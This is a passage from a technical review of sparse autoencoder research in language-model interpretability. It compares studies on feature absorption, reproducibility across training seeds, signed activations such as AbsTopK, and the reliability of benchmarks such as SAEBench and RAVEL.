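The loss of two percentage points seems a small drawback given that most of the absorption was removed. Training also took about 50 per cent longer. The two designs scored about equally on interpretability when a language model wrote and tested descriptions of their features. The Batch TopK features had many more gaps, so such scores seem to be a poor way of detecting them.

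The word "short" now activates two features instead of one. This makes the activation table less tidy but the concept table tidier, because the S feature covers all its cases and the "short" feature no longer includes the letter. Judging the dictionaries by how few features each word activates would favor the one with absorption.

The nested design has costs, including the feature hedging in its smallest sets. Much of the evidence for it comes from the first-letter spelling test, which *Tree SAE* (2026) also uses to evaluate a later hierarchical design. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting does not guarantee that separate training runs will find the same features.

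### Different seeds, different features

SAE training starts from random weights, which should hardly matter if the data determine the features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. The runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random seed.

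They paired the features of the two SAEs one to one to make the paired directions as similar as possible, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42 per cent of the features were shared, and 30 per cent on Llama 3 8B with 131,072 features.

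Training more SAEs reduced the number of unmatched features only slowly. With nine seeds, about 35 per cent of an SAE's features still had no match in the other eight. Some of these were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single run therefore misses concepts that another run would find. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

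*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the instability is less serious than it seems. For each feature, they estimated the probability that a similar one would reappear in a new run. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare details of wording or spelling, but together they reflected low-dimensional subspaces that recurred across runs. On artificial data, SAEs could recover the subspace of a multi-dimensional concept but divided it into different features in each run.

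As in the rotation problem of factor analysis, the data do not determine the axes within such a subspace. Requiring one concept per feature means choosing those axes anyway, and the whole subspace would be a better unit to interpret.

### Recurring features and returning parents

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg found more stability when they tested their theory of atomic features, which predicts that common features persist as dictionaries grow. They trained TopK SAEs on Gemini and Nemotron embeddings of 90 million texts. In the dictionaries of 4,096 features, 73 per cent of the Gemini directions and 69 per cent of the Nemotron ones had a match, defined as a cosine of at least 0.7, in all five larger sizes, from 8,192 to 131,072. When they compared activations instead of directions, the figures were 60 and 66 per cent.

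The theory also predicts that dictionaries trained on different texts will share the features common in both. Between 26 and 59 per cent of SAE directions matched across pairs of training sets. For principal components, the directions along which the data vary most, the figure was at most 15 per cent and usually close to zero. Similarity between the texts therefore does not seem enough to explain the SAE matches.

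Peng, Kleinberg and Garg's third prediction is that a general feature that splits as the dictionary grows should return once the dictionary has room for both the general concept and its special cases. They looked for the best feature for texts beginning with "a" and measured how often it fired on texts with particular two-letter beginnings.

| Dictionary size | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
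| 512 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

The middle dictionary has separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as", and each also contains some of the general "a" direction. The "ab" feature, for example, is 0.85 of "ab" plus 0.36 of "a". The largest dictionary has both the general feature and the specific ones. (The weights use that dictionary's own directions as the standard, so its features are pure by definition. The firing rates in the table don't depend on that choice.)

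A polysemantic feature split in a similar way. In the Gemini dictionary with 4,096 features, one feature responded to mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. The largest dictionary had separate features for these. This suggests that some secondary loadings arise because a dictionary has too few features and disappear in larger ones, so it would be wrong to treat them as part of the network's structure.

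But the number of active features also rose with dictionary size, from 32 in the smallest dictionaries to 128 in the two largest. When Peng, Kleinberg and Garg allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active features as the largest ones, the dip in the middle disappeared. They suggest that splitting may mainly come from too strict a limit on the number of active features. If so, enforcing strict sparsity in the activation table causes some of the impurity in the concept table.

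### Why the stability results differ

The results differ partly because their percentages cover different sets of features. Seventy per cent of 4,096 is about 2,900 features, which is only 2 per cent of a dictionary with 131,072. Paulo and Belrose's figures include every feature of a wide dictionary, even the rare ones. Both results would fit if common features were stable and rare ones varied between dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in wider dictionaries. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg found that common features were more likely to persist. When they compared dictionaries of equal size, each with 16,384 features but trained on different texts, their range of 26 to 59 per cent included Paulo and Belrose's figure of 42.

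The type of model probably matters too. Paulo and Belrose used activations at individual tokens, where many features respond to small details of spelling or punctuation. An embedding model compresses a whole passage into one vector, so it is less likely to keep such details. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg suggest the residual stream of language models as a natural next test. Until someone runs that test, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg's results are only weak evidence against the absorption that Chanin and colleagues found in the residual stream.

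Their theory also assumes that a specific concept can be stronger than the general one, which rules out absorption of the kind in the dog example. If an input contained "labrador" at strength 1 and "dog" at only 0.5, full absorption would require the dog feature to have an activation of −0.5, which is impossible. Nobody knows how often specific concepts are stronger than general ones in real networks.

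The effect of sparsity is less clear. Allowing more active features brought back the general features in the embedding models, but it reduced the overlap between seeds in Paulo and Belrose's experiments. Both results could be right if an intermediate number is best, because an SAE with too few active features merges concepts that occur together, while one with too many may use the extra features to fit details that have no unique decomposition. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap between seeds in SAEs with an L1 penalty than in TopK SAEs.

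The rules for matching also differ. Paulo and Belrose required the encoder and decoder to agree, whereas the 70 per cent figure uses decoder directions alone. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports both a loose and a strict version of this comparison, because the same two dictionaries can look more or less stable depending on the rule. The threshold also has a large effect. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg matched about 11,000 features between their largest Gemini and Nemotron dictionaries at an activation correlation threshold of 0.7, and about 27,000 at 0.5.

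Even a cosine threshold of 0.7 is lenient for comparing small secondary loadings. It allows an angle of about 45 degrees, so a pure dog feature would match one that points halfway between dogs and labradors. If two features both have a loading of 0.95 on tigers, but one has a loading of 0.31 on cars and the other −0.31, their cosine is 0.81, and they would count as the same feature although their secondary loadings have opposite signs. High matching rates are therefore evidence that the main loadings are reproducible, but not that the secondary ones are.

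## Tests against human labels and by intervention

Matching dictionaries to each other shows which features recur, but a recurring feature need not correspond to anything a person would name. Klotz and colleagues compared features with labels that people had already given to images. They trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 features on the outputs of two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2. One set of images shows birds, labelled with 312 attributes such as bill shape and belly pattern, and the other shows everyday scenes, labelled with 80 kinds of object.

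### One feature or a small group

The simplest comparison finds the single best feature for each label. Klotz and colleagues count a feature as "on" whenever its activation is above zero, compute its F1 score against the label, and keep the feature with the highest score. This gives a low score to a dictionary that spreads a concept over several features, so they also match each label with a small group:

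1. Choose the feature that best matches the images with the label, giving more weight to precision than to coverage.
2. Set aside the labelled images on which that feature is on.
3. Choose the feature that best matches the labelled images that remain.
4. Stop when another feature would no longer raise the group's F1, or when the group has three features.

The group counts as on if any of its members is on. In a made-up example, 20 of 100 bird photographs show a striped belly, and a dictionary might split this concept in either of two ways.

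| Split | Feature or group | Photos where it is on | Striped bellies among them | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By species | Striped bellies of sparrows | 12 | 12 | 0.75 |
| By species | Striped bellies of woodpeckers | 10 | 8 | 0.53 |
| By species | Either feature | 22 | 20 | 0.95 |
| By part | Stripes anywhere | 40 | 20 | 0.67 |
| By part | Visible belly | 50 | 20 | 0.57 |
| By part | Either feature | 65 | 20 | 0.47 |
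| By part | Both features | 25 | 20 | 0.89 |

If the dictionary splits the concept by species, the algorithm chooses the sparrow feature, then the woodpecker feature, and reaches 0.95. Klotz and colleagues give the example of a split by part, with one feature for stripes and one for bellies. Once their algorithm has chosen the stripe feature, no striped belly remains to be explained, so it stops at 0.67. Requiring both features would give 0.89, but the algorithm never tries this combination. (The paper's formula for the final score uses "and", but the algorithm and the later test on edited images both use "or".) The group scores may therefore underrate dictionaries that express a concept through a combination of features.

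Larger dictionaries and larger groups are more likely to produce an accidental match. Klotz and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the score of an untrained SAE of the same size, matched in the same way. Even after the correction, groups matched the labels better than single features did for all four SAE designs. The gap was widest on DINOv2, where single features scored poorly at every dictionary size. The scores also depended on how the group members were chosen. For Matryoshka SAEs trained on CLIP's outputs for everyday scenes, groups of up to ten features had corrected scores of 0.34 for dictionaries of 256 features and 0.40 for dictionaries of 2,048. Groups made of the ten best individual features scored 0.08 and 0.16.

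One feature per concept is thus a poor description of these dictionaries, and using a small group of features for each concept only partly helps. On bird images encoded with CLIP, all the SAEs performed well below linear probes trained on the labels. When Klotz and colleagues allowed up to 20 features per group, half of the 312 bird attributes still needed no more than five.

A good group score does not show that each feature represents only one concept, because the same feature can belong to several groups. A feature for yellow might help to match yellow heads, yellow crowns and yellow throats. In the paper's examples, some mismatches come from the labels. Features chosen for orange upper parts also responded to birds with orange underparts, so they seem to represent the colour without its position. Other mismatches seem to arise because features mix concepts that occur together. The best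 feature for "sports ball" responded most strongly to four tennis scenes, one of which had no visible ball.

Counting features as on or off also hides the size of a secondary loading. A feature that responds strongly to horses and faintly to dogs counts as fully on for both. Klotz and colleagues chose this approach deliberately, because they regard a feature whose strength distinguishes several concepts as insufficiently separated. They also tried a matching method that uses activation strengths, and it did worse in nearly every test on edited images. That method allows only positive weights, so, like the on-or-off groups, it cannot subtract one feature from another. Neither method would therefore show whether secondary loadings cancel within a group.

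### Changing one attribute of an image

A feature can match a label for the wrong reason, as the tennis example shows. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to make pairs of images that differ in one attribute. In 2,933 pairs a bird changes, for instance from a solid to a striped belly, and in 2,534 pairs an object disappears from a scene. They checked by eye all the scene pairs and the bird pairs that a classifier had flagged. A blind recheck suggests that about 10 per cent of the unflagged bird pairs are faulty.

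The score adds the increase in how often one group is on after the edit to the decrease in how often the other is on. If the "striped" group goes from being on in 20 per cent of the images to 70 per cent, and the "solid" group falls from 80 to 50 per cent, the score is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 out of a possible 2. Untrained SAEs score close to zero.

For CLIP and the bird images, the two kinds of test gave these results as the dictionaries grew:

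| SAE design | Match with labels | Response to edits |
|---|---|---|
| Batch TopK | Best at 512 features | Similar pattern |
| Matryoshka | Best at 256 | Similar pattern |
| TopK | Rises up to 2,048 | Peaks early, then falls sharply |
| JumpReLU | Rises from 512 to 4,096 | Roughly steady for groups |

On everyday scenes, larger dictionaries matched the labels better in all four designs, with little gain beyond about 1,000 features. As the dictionaries grew, their response to edits improved at first but then declined in every design except Matryoshka. Where it declined, the extra features seem to fit coincidental patterns in the labelled images. Feature splitting could also contribute to the decline, since detecting an edited bird may require a narrow feature that the matching did not select.

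The decline was much milder on DINOv2, and Matryoshka SAEs responded best to bird edits at the largest sizes, so the decline does not apply to all large dictionaries. The number of active features also mattered, with 16 or 32 giving the best compromise between the two tests in TopK dictionaries of 1,024 features.

Klotz and colleagues also used the edited pairs to measure side effects, counting how often a group switched on or off when its own attribute had not changed. This happened in 12 per cent of cases for scenes and 21 per cent for birds. The figure for birds is high for features that supposedly stand for single attributes, though the researchers consider both figures low. Some of these responses may come from imperfect edits, and others from features that belong to more than one group.

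### Sets of features and the meaning of a phrase

If each active feature stood for one concept, adding a compatible adjective to a noun should add features and remove few, since a yellow shovel is still a shovel. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested this with 200 nouns and up to five adjectives each, in sentences such as "This is a yellow shovel." They recorded which features were active at the noun with and without the adjectives.

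When adjectives were added to a noun, typically 20 to 60 per cent of the noun's features switched off. The share grew with more adjectives, and often in deeper layers too. TopK SAEs cannot pass this test because their number of active features is fixed, so each new one must displace another. Other designs can pass it. On artificial data with 70 known features, sufficiently wide SAEs kept nearly all the features of two concepts when these were combined.

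Matryoshka SAEs, which reduce feature absorption, showed similar losses. This is evidence against the explanation that a feature for yellow shovels replaced the one for shovels. Many of the lost features had been active in an earlier layer, about 60 per cent of them in the middle of the network. Of these, around 80 per cent had encoder values close to zero at the noun when they disappeared, so the adjective had not driven them strongly negative. A list of active features does not show whether a feature dropped slightly or far below the threshold.

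Some losses may also be correct, because the activation at "shovel" can encode more than the word's meaning. For example, it can encode that the noun comes directly after "a", which is no longer true in "a yellow shovel". The experiment is therefore good evidence against reading the active features as a list of the phrase's meanings, but weaker evidence that individual features are impure.

Bolik and colleagues also compared human judgements with the overlap between feature sets. Feature sets sorted words into categories such as birds slightly less well than the raw activations did. Within a category, the overlap barely correlated with people's ratings of how typical each member is. For example, people rate a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin.

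### Side effects of changing one concept

If a feature has a secondary loading on another concept, changing the feature inside a model should also affect that concept. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built an early test of this kind, *RAVEL*, from facts about cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, objects and occupations.

Suppose a method has found the features for a city's continent. The researcher gives Llama 2 7B the prompt "Paris is in the continent of" and replaces the values of those features with the values they have for Tokyo. The model should answer "Asia". After the same replacement, it should still answer "French" when asked what people in Paris speak. The score is the average of how often the target attribute changes as intended and how often the other attributes stay the same.

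| Method | Score on new entities | Score on new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Subspace trained to change the target | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Subspace also trained to leave the rest alone | 60.1 | 65.6 |

The SAE result is worse than it looks, because if a model answers every question correctly, an intervention that does nothing scores 50 by this formula. It never changes the target, but it never disturbs anything else either. But the SAE was an early design with an L1 penalty, and its reconstruction error altered the activations before any feature was changed. The trained subspaces also had the advantage of examples showing what each intervention should do.

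None of the five supervised methods could fully separate a city's country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude, though they could separate language from continent. These shared failures suggest that the attributes overlap in the network itself. If so, a dictionary with perfectly separate features for country and language would misdescribe how the model uses them. However, Huang and colleagues' score also counts some sensible inferences as failures, such as a change in Paris's continent when its country is changed to Japan.

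In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) proposed a test that needs fewer resources, called targeted probe perturbation. The researcher trains a probe for each of several similar concepts, removes the features most closely tied to one concept, and measures how much each probe's accuracy falls. If removing the features for "nurse" lowers the nurse probe's accuracy by 20 percentage points and the other probes' accuracy by 5 points on average, the score is the difference, 0.15. A dictionary whose nurse features also carry information about doctors would score lower.

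Targeted probe perturbation became part of *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of eight evaluations with results for more than 200 SAEs. In principle it measures the kind of secondary loading at issue here, but its scores are unreliable. Chanin checked how much scores changed when an SAE was retested with a new random seed, whether they matched the truth on artificial data, and whether they distinguished early from late stages of training. Targeted probe perturbation failed more than one of these checks at its standard settings, as did a related test that removes spurious correlations. Chanin recommends against using either test to evaluate SAEs.

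### Factor analysis inside regions of activation space

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, applied factor analysis itself to language models. Their method, a mixture of factor analysers, divides the activation space into regions and fits a factor model in each, with its own centre and loadings. They trained versions with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions, with ten factors per region, on activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. One region covers film and fiction genres, and its factors separate fantasy, television and detective stories. Another covers the word "National" in different contexts.

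The model assumes normal factors, so the loadings inside a region are fixed only up to rotation, with 45 free angles for ten factors. Shafran and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the whole subspace as the meaningful unit. They still label single factors by the texts at their two extremes, and the labellers nearly always found a pattern, but another rotation might divide the genres differently. An analyst could try varimax within each region, in case the real scores are heavy-tailed rather than normal.

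The method did well at locating the parts of an activation that control an answer. The table gives its accuracy on three city attributes from *RAVEL* and on a task about the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. The last column shows, for comparison, the accuracy of a supervised method that trains a subspace to change the target.

| Model | Task | SAE | Mixture of factor analysers | Supervised subspace |
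|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Continent | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Language | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Country | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Answer position | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Continent | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Language | 56.8 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Country | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Answer position | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

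The mixture beat the SAE on all eight tasks, but the loadings did not always account for its advantage. When Shafran and colleagues restricted the method to the regions' centres on Gemma, the scores for the city attributes hardly changed. But the score for answer position fell from 80 to 39, so that task relied on the variation within regions. To use that variation, the method selects individual columns of the loading table, so its score could depend on the arbitrary rotation.

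To test steering, they moved the model's activation part of the way towards a region's centre and had a language model judge the resulting text for the intended concept and for fluency. The median score was roughly twice that of SAE features on Gemma and about a third higher on Llama, apart from weak results in one Llama layer. Prompting still worked better. The experiment used only the centres, so it supports dividing the space into regions but does not test the loadings.

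Shafran and colleagues also report that 96 per cent of the mixture's reconstruction, weighted by size, came from interpretable parts, compared with 29 per cent for SAEs. The comparison favours the mixture because it has only two parts to interpret, the centre and the combined effect of all ten factors, whereas the judges had to relate each active SAE feature to the text separately.

### Steering towards a whole category

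A concept such as "animals" covers many instances, so one direction may not be enough to represent it. *MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) compared ten methods on six such concepts: animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years. One of the methods was ordinary factor analysis, fitted to activations recorded just before a word for the concept.

For most methods, they drew random points from the subspace that the method had found and moved the model's activation towards each point. A language model then judged whether the output mentioned the concept, read fluently and followed the original instruction. A fourth measure, diversity, rewarded outputs that covered many kinds of animal over outputs that kept returning to cats. Each measure runs from 0 to 2, and the overall score is their harmonic mean. These are the results for the smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, averaged over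 the concepts:

| Method | Concept | Diversity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| SAE features | 0.63 | 1.18 | 0.99 |
| Single direction (difference in means) | 0.63 | 1.42 | 1.04 |
| Random directions around the concept's mean | 1.12 | 1.53 | 1.39 |
| Mixture of factor analysers | 1.37 | 1.44 | 1.40 |
| Factor analysis | 1.64 | 1.52 | 1.58 |

Factor analysis did much better than SAE features, but most of its advantage came from centring its samples on the average activation for the concept, while the SAE samples were centred on zero. Even random directions around that average scored 1.39 on this model, although they did considerably worse on the three larger ones. Factor analysis also learned from examples of the concept, whereas the SAEs were trained on general text.

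The success of factor analysis does not support simple structure, because this kind of steering doesn't require a choice of axes. Appapogu and colleagues drew their samples from a normal distribution with equal variance in every direction within the subspace, so rotation would not change it. Loadings that spanned the same subspace would have received the same score whether they had perfect simple structure, balanced secondary loadings or no pattern at all.

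Prompting generally did best on the larger models. One exception was the days of the week on Gemma 3 27B, where a closed curve through the seven days scored 1.93, against 1.87 for prompting, 1.84 for factor analysis and 1.31 for SAE features.

### How far to trust automated scores

Most features of a language model have no human labels, so researchers rely on automated measures of interpretability, some of which fail basic checks. When Klotz and colleagues applied a published monosemanticity score to their image SAEs, it hardly distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones or from random activations.

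Mencattini and colleagues tested nine of the *SAEBench* measures against their theory that purer features require more reconstruction error or more active features. They compared pairs of SAEs trained on Gemma activations in which one SAE had no more active features and no larger error than the other, and was lower on at least one of the two. They expected a valid measure not to score that SAE as purer. The table shows how often five of the measures scored it as purer. Random scores would do so half the time.

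| Measure | TopK SAEs | ReLU SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | 89% | 99% |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 53% | 86% |
| Absorption | 48% | 77% |
| Feature splitting | 44% | 41% |
| Detection of labelled concepts | 35% | 71% |

Automated interpretability, in which a language model describes each feature and then tests the description, did worst of the nine despite being the most expensive. In 89 per cent of the TopK pairs, the SAE with the advantage in sparsity and error also had the better interpretability score.

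The audit applies a theorem about the best possible SAEs to individual trained ones. But the theorem does not imply that an SAE with lower error is always less pure than one with higher error. An SAE stopped halfway through training may well have larger errors and less pure features than the finished version, and the same may be true of a small dictionary compared with a large one. The SAEs in the suite differ in size and training time, so a measure could rank such pairs correctly and still fail the audit.

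Mencattini and colleagues describe their criterion as a necessary condition for a valid measure, and their audit as evidence of misalignment rather than a definitive measurement of interpretability. Calling the criterion necessary is too strong for individual SAEs. A fairer audit would compare SAEs of the same size, trained equally long on artificial activations whose concepts are known, so that the researcher can compute each dictionary's true polysemanticity.

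## Signed features and balanced secondary loadings in dictionaries

Secondary loadings can balance only if some of them are negative. An SAE's activations can be negative, and so can its features' loadings on concepts, but balance depends on the loadings.

### Negative activations and negative loadings

An SAE whose activations cannot be negative can still learn negative loadings. One tiger feature might contain 0.98 of the tiger concept and −0.2 of the car concept, and a second tiger feature with +0.2 of the car concept would balance it.

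A negative activation reverses the whole direction, so the ratio between the loadings stays the same. At strength −1, for example, the first feature subtracts 0.98 of "tiger" and adds 0.2 of "car". If all the tiger features have the same positive loading on cars, activating one negatively removes some "car" but also a proportional amount of "tiger". Signed activations therefore don't balance the secondary loadings, but they do let one feature represent two opposite concepts, such as male and female, which would otherwise take two features.

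Most dictionary designs don't allow negative activations. *BehaviorBox* (2025), which uses an SAE to find kinds of text on which language models perform differently, keeps activations non-negative so that features only add to one another. This makes a list of active features easier to read, since none of them can mean the reverse of what it usually means.

### AbsTopK

*AbsTopK* (October 2025) argues that requiring non-negative activations wastes features. It starts from a standard method for finding sparse activations for a fixed dictionary, which alternates between reducing the reconstruction error and applying a sparsity rule. An SAE's encoder performs roughly one such step with learned weights. ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK correspond to three sparsity rules that also require non-negative activations. Without that requirement, the TopK rule becomes AbsTopK, which keeps the K activations with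 the largest absolute values, with their signs. In one example, a single feature is positive at "man" and negative at "woman" in otherwise identical sentences.

The experiments covered GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. At most sparsity levels, AbsTopK had lower reconstruction error than TopK and JumpReLU. The paper also compares the three designs on six *SAEBench* tasks at two layers of each model. AbsTopK had the best score in 40 of the 48 comparisons, tied in one and lost in seven.

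This record is less impressive than it looks. Sixteen of the wins came from targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal, the two tests that Chanin later advised against. On the other four tasks, AbsTopK won 24 of 32 comparisons, some by only 0.01, and the scores have no error bars.

The steering results are also close. At one layer of Qwen3 4B, steering with AbsTopK raised the score on HarmBench, a safety test with harmful requests, from 17.0 to 81.3. TopK raised it to 78.2, and a single direction computed from labelled examples raised it to 80.6. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the score fell from 77.3 to 75.9 with AbsTopK and to 75.2 with TopK.

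### A replication with mixed results

Nelson and colleagues used AbsTopK as the first step towards their identifiable SAE (May 2026). They trained an AbsTopK SAE and an ordinary TopK SAE in the same way, each with 4,096 features, 40 of them active. The agreement columns show the average cosine between matched directions from separate training runs.

| Data | Error, TopK | Error, AbsTopK | Agreement, TopK | Agreement, AbsTopK |
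|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, random directions | 0.447 | 0.318 | 0.606 | 0.935 |
| Artificial, clustered directions | 0.357 | 0.303 | 0.633 | 0.804 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.166 | 0.177 | 0.813 | 0.873 |
| DINOv2 (images) | 0.217 | 0.235 | 0.836 | 0.862 |

AbsTopK made the directions more reproducible in every case, but on real activations it increased the error by 7 to 8 per cent. On Pythia-160M it also did worse than TopK at removing spurious correlations (0.330 against 0.381) and on targeted probe perturbation (0.031 against 0.043). Nelson and colleagues note that the spurious correlation test sets features to zero, which may favour TopK, where zero clearly means that a concept is absent.

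The artificial data favoured AbsTopK by construction. Nelson and colleagues drew the true activations from a normal distribution and kept the 40 largest in absolute value, so about half were negative. If most concepts in a language model are either present or absent, signed activations would help much less there.

That can't explain why AbsTopK did worse. AbsTopK allows every set of activations that TopK allows, so with the same dictionary size and K, its lowest possible error can't be higher than TopK's. The cause must be the encoder or the training. The layer of two neurons and three concepts shows how an encoder could cause it. When only the first concept is present, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. With K = 2, TopK keeps the 1, sets the negative readings to zero and rebuilds the vector exactly. AbsTopK also keeps one of the −0.5 readings, which is only interference, and has a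 squared error of 0.25.

A better encoder can correct for interference. When Nelson and colleagues replaced the simple encoder with one that refines its answer over five steps, and also encouraged near-perpendicular directions, the error on Pythia-160M fell to 0.148 with signed activations. This result is consistent with the interference explanation but doesn't prove it, because they did not try the new encoder with ordinary TopK. The features also became less reproducible, with agreement between directions falling to 0.797, below the TopK baseline.

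Nelson and colleagues suspect that they and *AbsTopK* disagree because of differences in training. One possible cause is dead features, which never fire. Nelson and colleagues added a loss term that prevents them, while *AbsTopK* lists no such term in its training description. A signed feature can fire with either sign, so it is probably less likely to die, and AbsTopK would then look best against a baseline with many dead features. The number of active features is a less likely cause, because *AbsTopK* found an advantage over a wide range of values.

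### Sign-aware gated SAEs

Dead features also complicate a third set of experiments, reported in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026). Each feature of the gated SAE stays off within a range around zero, and its activation is positive above that range and negative below it.

If signed features replace pairs of opposite ones, a signed dictionary should need fewer features. Wieciech and colleagues therefore compared signed dictionaries of 16,384 features with ordinary gated dictionaries of 32,768 and 16,384 features. The table shows the difference in R² (the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction explains) with 64 features active on average. A positive difference means that the signed dictionary explained more of the variance.

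| Model | Activations | Against twice the width | Against the same width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | MLP output | +0.016 | +0.017 |
| Pythia-1B | Attention output | −0.008 | −0.008 |
| Pythia-1B | Residual stream | +0.0005 | +0.0001 |
| SmolLM3-3B | MLP output | +0.022 | +0.013 |
| SmolLM3-3B | Attention output | −0.007 | −0.006 |
| SmolLM3-3B | Residual stream | −0.001 | −0.002 |

The signed dictionary matched an ordinary one twice its size, but the last two columns are nearly the same, so doubling the ordinary dictionary hardly helped. This is probably mainly because many of the extra features were dead. In the Pythia-1B MLP output, 74 per cent of the features in the large gated dictionary never fired. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that signed features save space by merging pairs of opposite features.

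On those same activations, with 32,768 features in every dictionary, the sign-aware design had an R² of 0.741, the ordinary gated one 0.711 and AbsTopK 0.666. The sign-aware design did better than the non-negative gated one, but AbsTopK, which is also signed, did worse, so signs alone do not determine how well an SAE reconstructs. AbsTopK had the worst fit despite having no dead features here, so avoiding dead features does not ensure a good fit. Its encoder also differed from that of the other two designs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the selection rule.

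### What the two ends of a signed feature mean

Wieciech and colleagues also tested whether the positive and negative sides of a feature are opposites, as the example of "man" and "woman" suggests. They sampled 150 features that fired in both directions and gave two language models 12 passages from each side, without identifying the feature. The models described both sides and then classified how the two were related.

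| Pairs of text sets | Unrelated |
|---|---|
| Two sides of a sign-aware feature | 64% |
| Two sides of an AbsTopK feature | 59% |
| Two ordinary gated features with nearly opposite directions | 63% |
| Sides of different features, paired at random | 65% |

Both judges saw a coherent opposition in only 2 of the 135 sign-aware features on which they agreed. One of these contrasted concrete, countable nouns with abstract plural ones. The judges agreed only moderately, and both found the two sides at least partly interpretable in just 36 per cent of the features. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that signed activations recover natural opposites. Nearly opposite directions in an ordinary SAE don't seem to represent opposite concepts either.

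Interventions gave a more favourable result. Pushing a sign-aware feature up and down usually shifted the model's next-token predictions in opposite ways (average correlation −0.83). For random directions of the same size, the two shifts were positively correlated, which suggests that both mainly disrupted the model. Pushing a feature up and down can therefore have opposite effects on the model even if the feature doesn't represent a contrast that people would name.

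A signed feature with unrelated ends has two large loadings, so it is further from simple structure than the two features it replaces. Wieciech and colleagues calculate that if two equally common concepts never occur together and the cosine c between their directions is zero or less, one signed feature loses at least (1 + c)/2 of their combined squared length. The minimum loss is zero for exact opposites and a quarter for c = −0.5, where the best shared direction has a cosine of 0.87 with one concept and −0.87 with the other. These loadings have opposite signs, but they don't provide the balance that buffered simple structure requires, because that balance is among secondary loadings and these are both main loadings.

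### What a buffered dictionary would require

Beauducel's constraint can be applied to a feature dictionary by grouping the features by main concept. Within each group, the products of the features' main loadings and their secondary loadings on any other concept must sum to zero.

With 1,000 concepts this gives 999,000 equations. If the concepts are perpendicular, these equations mean that the sum of the directions in a group, each weighted by its main loading, must contain the group's main concept and none of the others.

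No one appears to have published a test or implementation of such a dictionary, so the calculations below are original. The most similar design is the weighted Matryoshka SAE of Chanin and colleagues, in which hedging and absorption cancel within a single loading.

### Cancellation needs features that fire together

Suppose six tiger features each have a main loading of 0.60 on "tiger". Three also have a loading of 0.15 on "car", and the other three have −0.15. If all six fire at strength 1, they add 3.6 of "tiger" and their "car" loadings cancel. If only two of the positive ones fire, they add 1.2 of "tiger" and 0.3 of "car", so the unwanted "car" part is 25 per cent of the "tiger" part.

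Balanced secondary loadings cancel in a questionnaire because everyone answers every item and the scale adds up all the answers. An SAE usually activates only a few features at a time, and the secondary loadings of those features may not cancel.

The next table shows the root-mean-square size of the unwanted part, relative to the wanted part, when a random subset of the six features fires at equal strength. The last column is for six features whose secondary loadings have the same size but independent random signs.

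| Features firing | Exactly balanced group | Random signs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 16% | 18% |
| 3 | 11% | 14% |
| 4 | 8% | 13% |
| 5 | 5% | 11% |
| 6 | 0% | 10% |

Exactly balancing the secondary loadings makes a large difference only when nearly all the features in the group are active. With one or two active features, it is hardly better than random signs, whereas secondary loadings of zero would remove the unwanted part in every row.

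SAE training also makes the features in a group less likely to fire together, because splitting and absorption tend to make related features, such as those for commas and full stops, mutually exclusive.

Representing a pure concept with balanced features also requires more active features. Suppose the only two tiger features are (0.98, 0.2) and (0.98, −0.2), where the second number is the loading on cars. Exactly reconstructing an input that contains only a tiger takes both features, each at strength 0.51, whereas a single pure feature would be enough. If the SAE uses only the first feature, the squared error is just 0.04, but the reconstruction contains about a fifth as much "car" as "tiger". A TopK SAE would often use only one tiger feature despite this error, which leaves room for another concept among its k active features.

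A researcher could instead require balance on average over many inputs by weighting each secondary loading by how often and how strongly its feature fires. The reconstructions would then contain the right amount of "car" on average, but any one of them could still contain too much or too little.

### The concept axes are unknown

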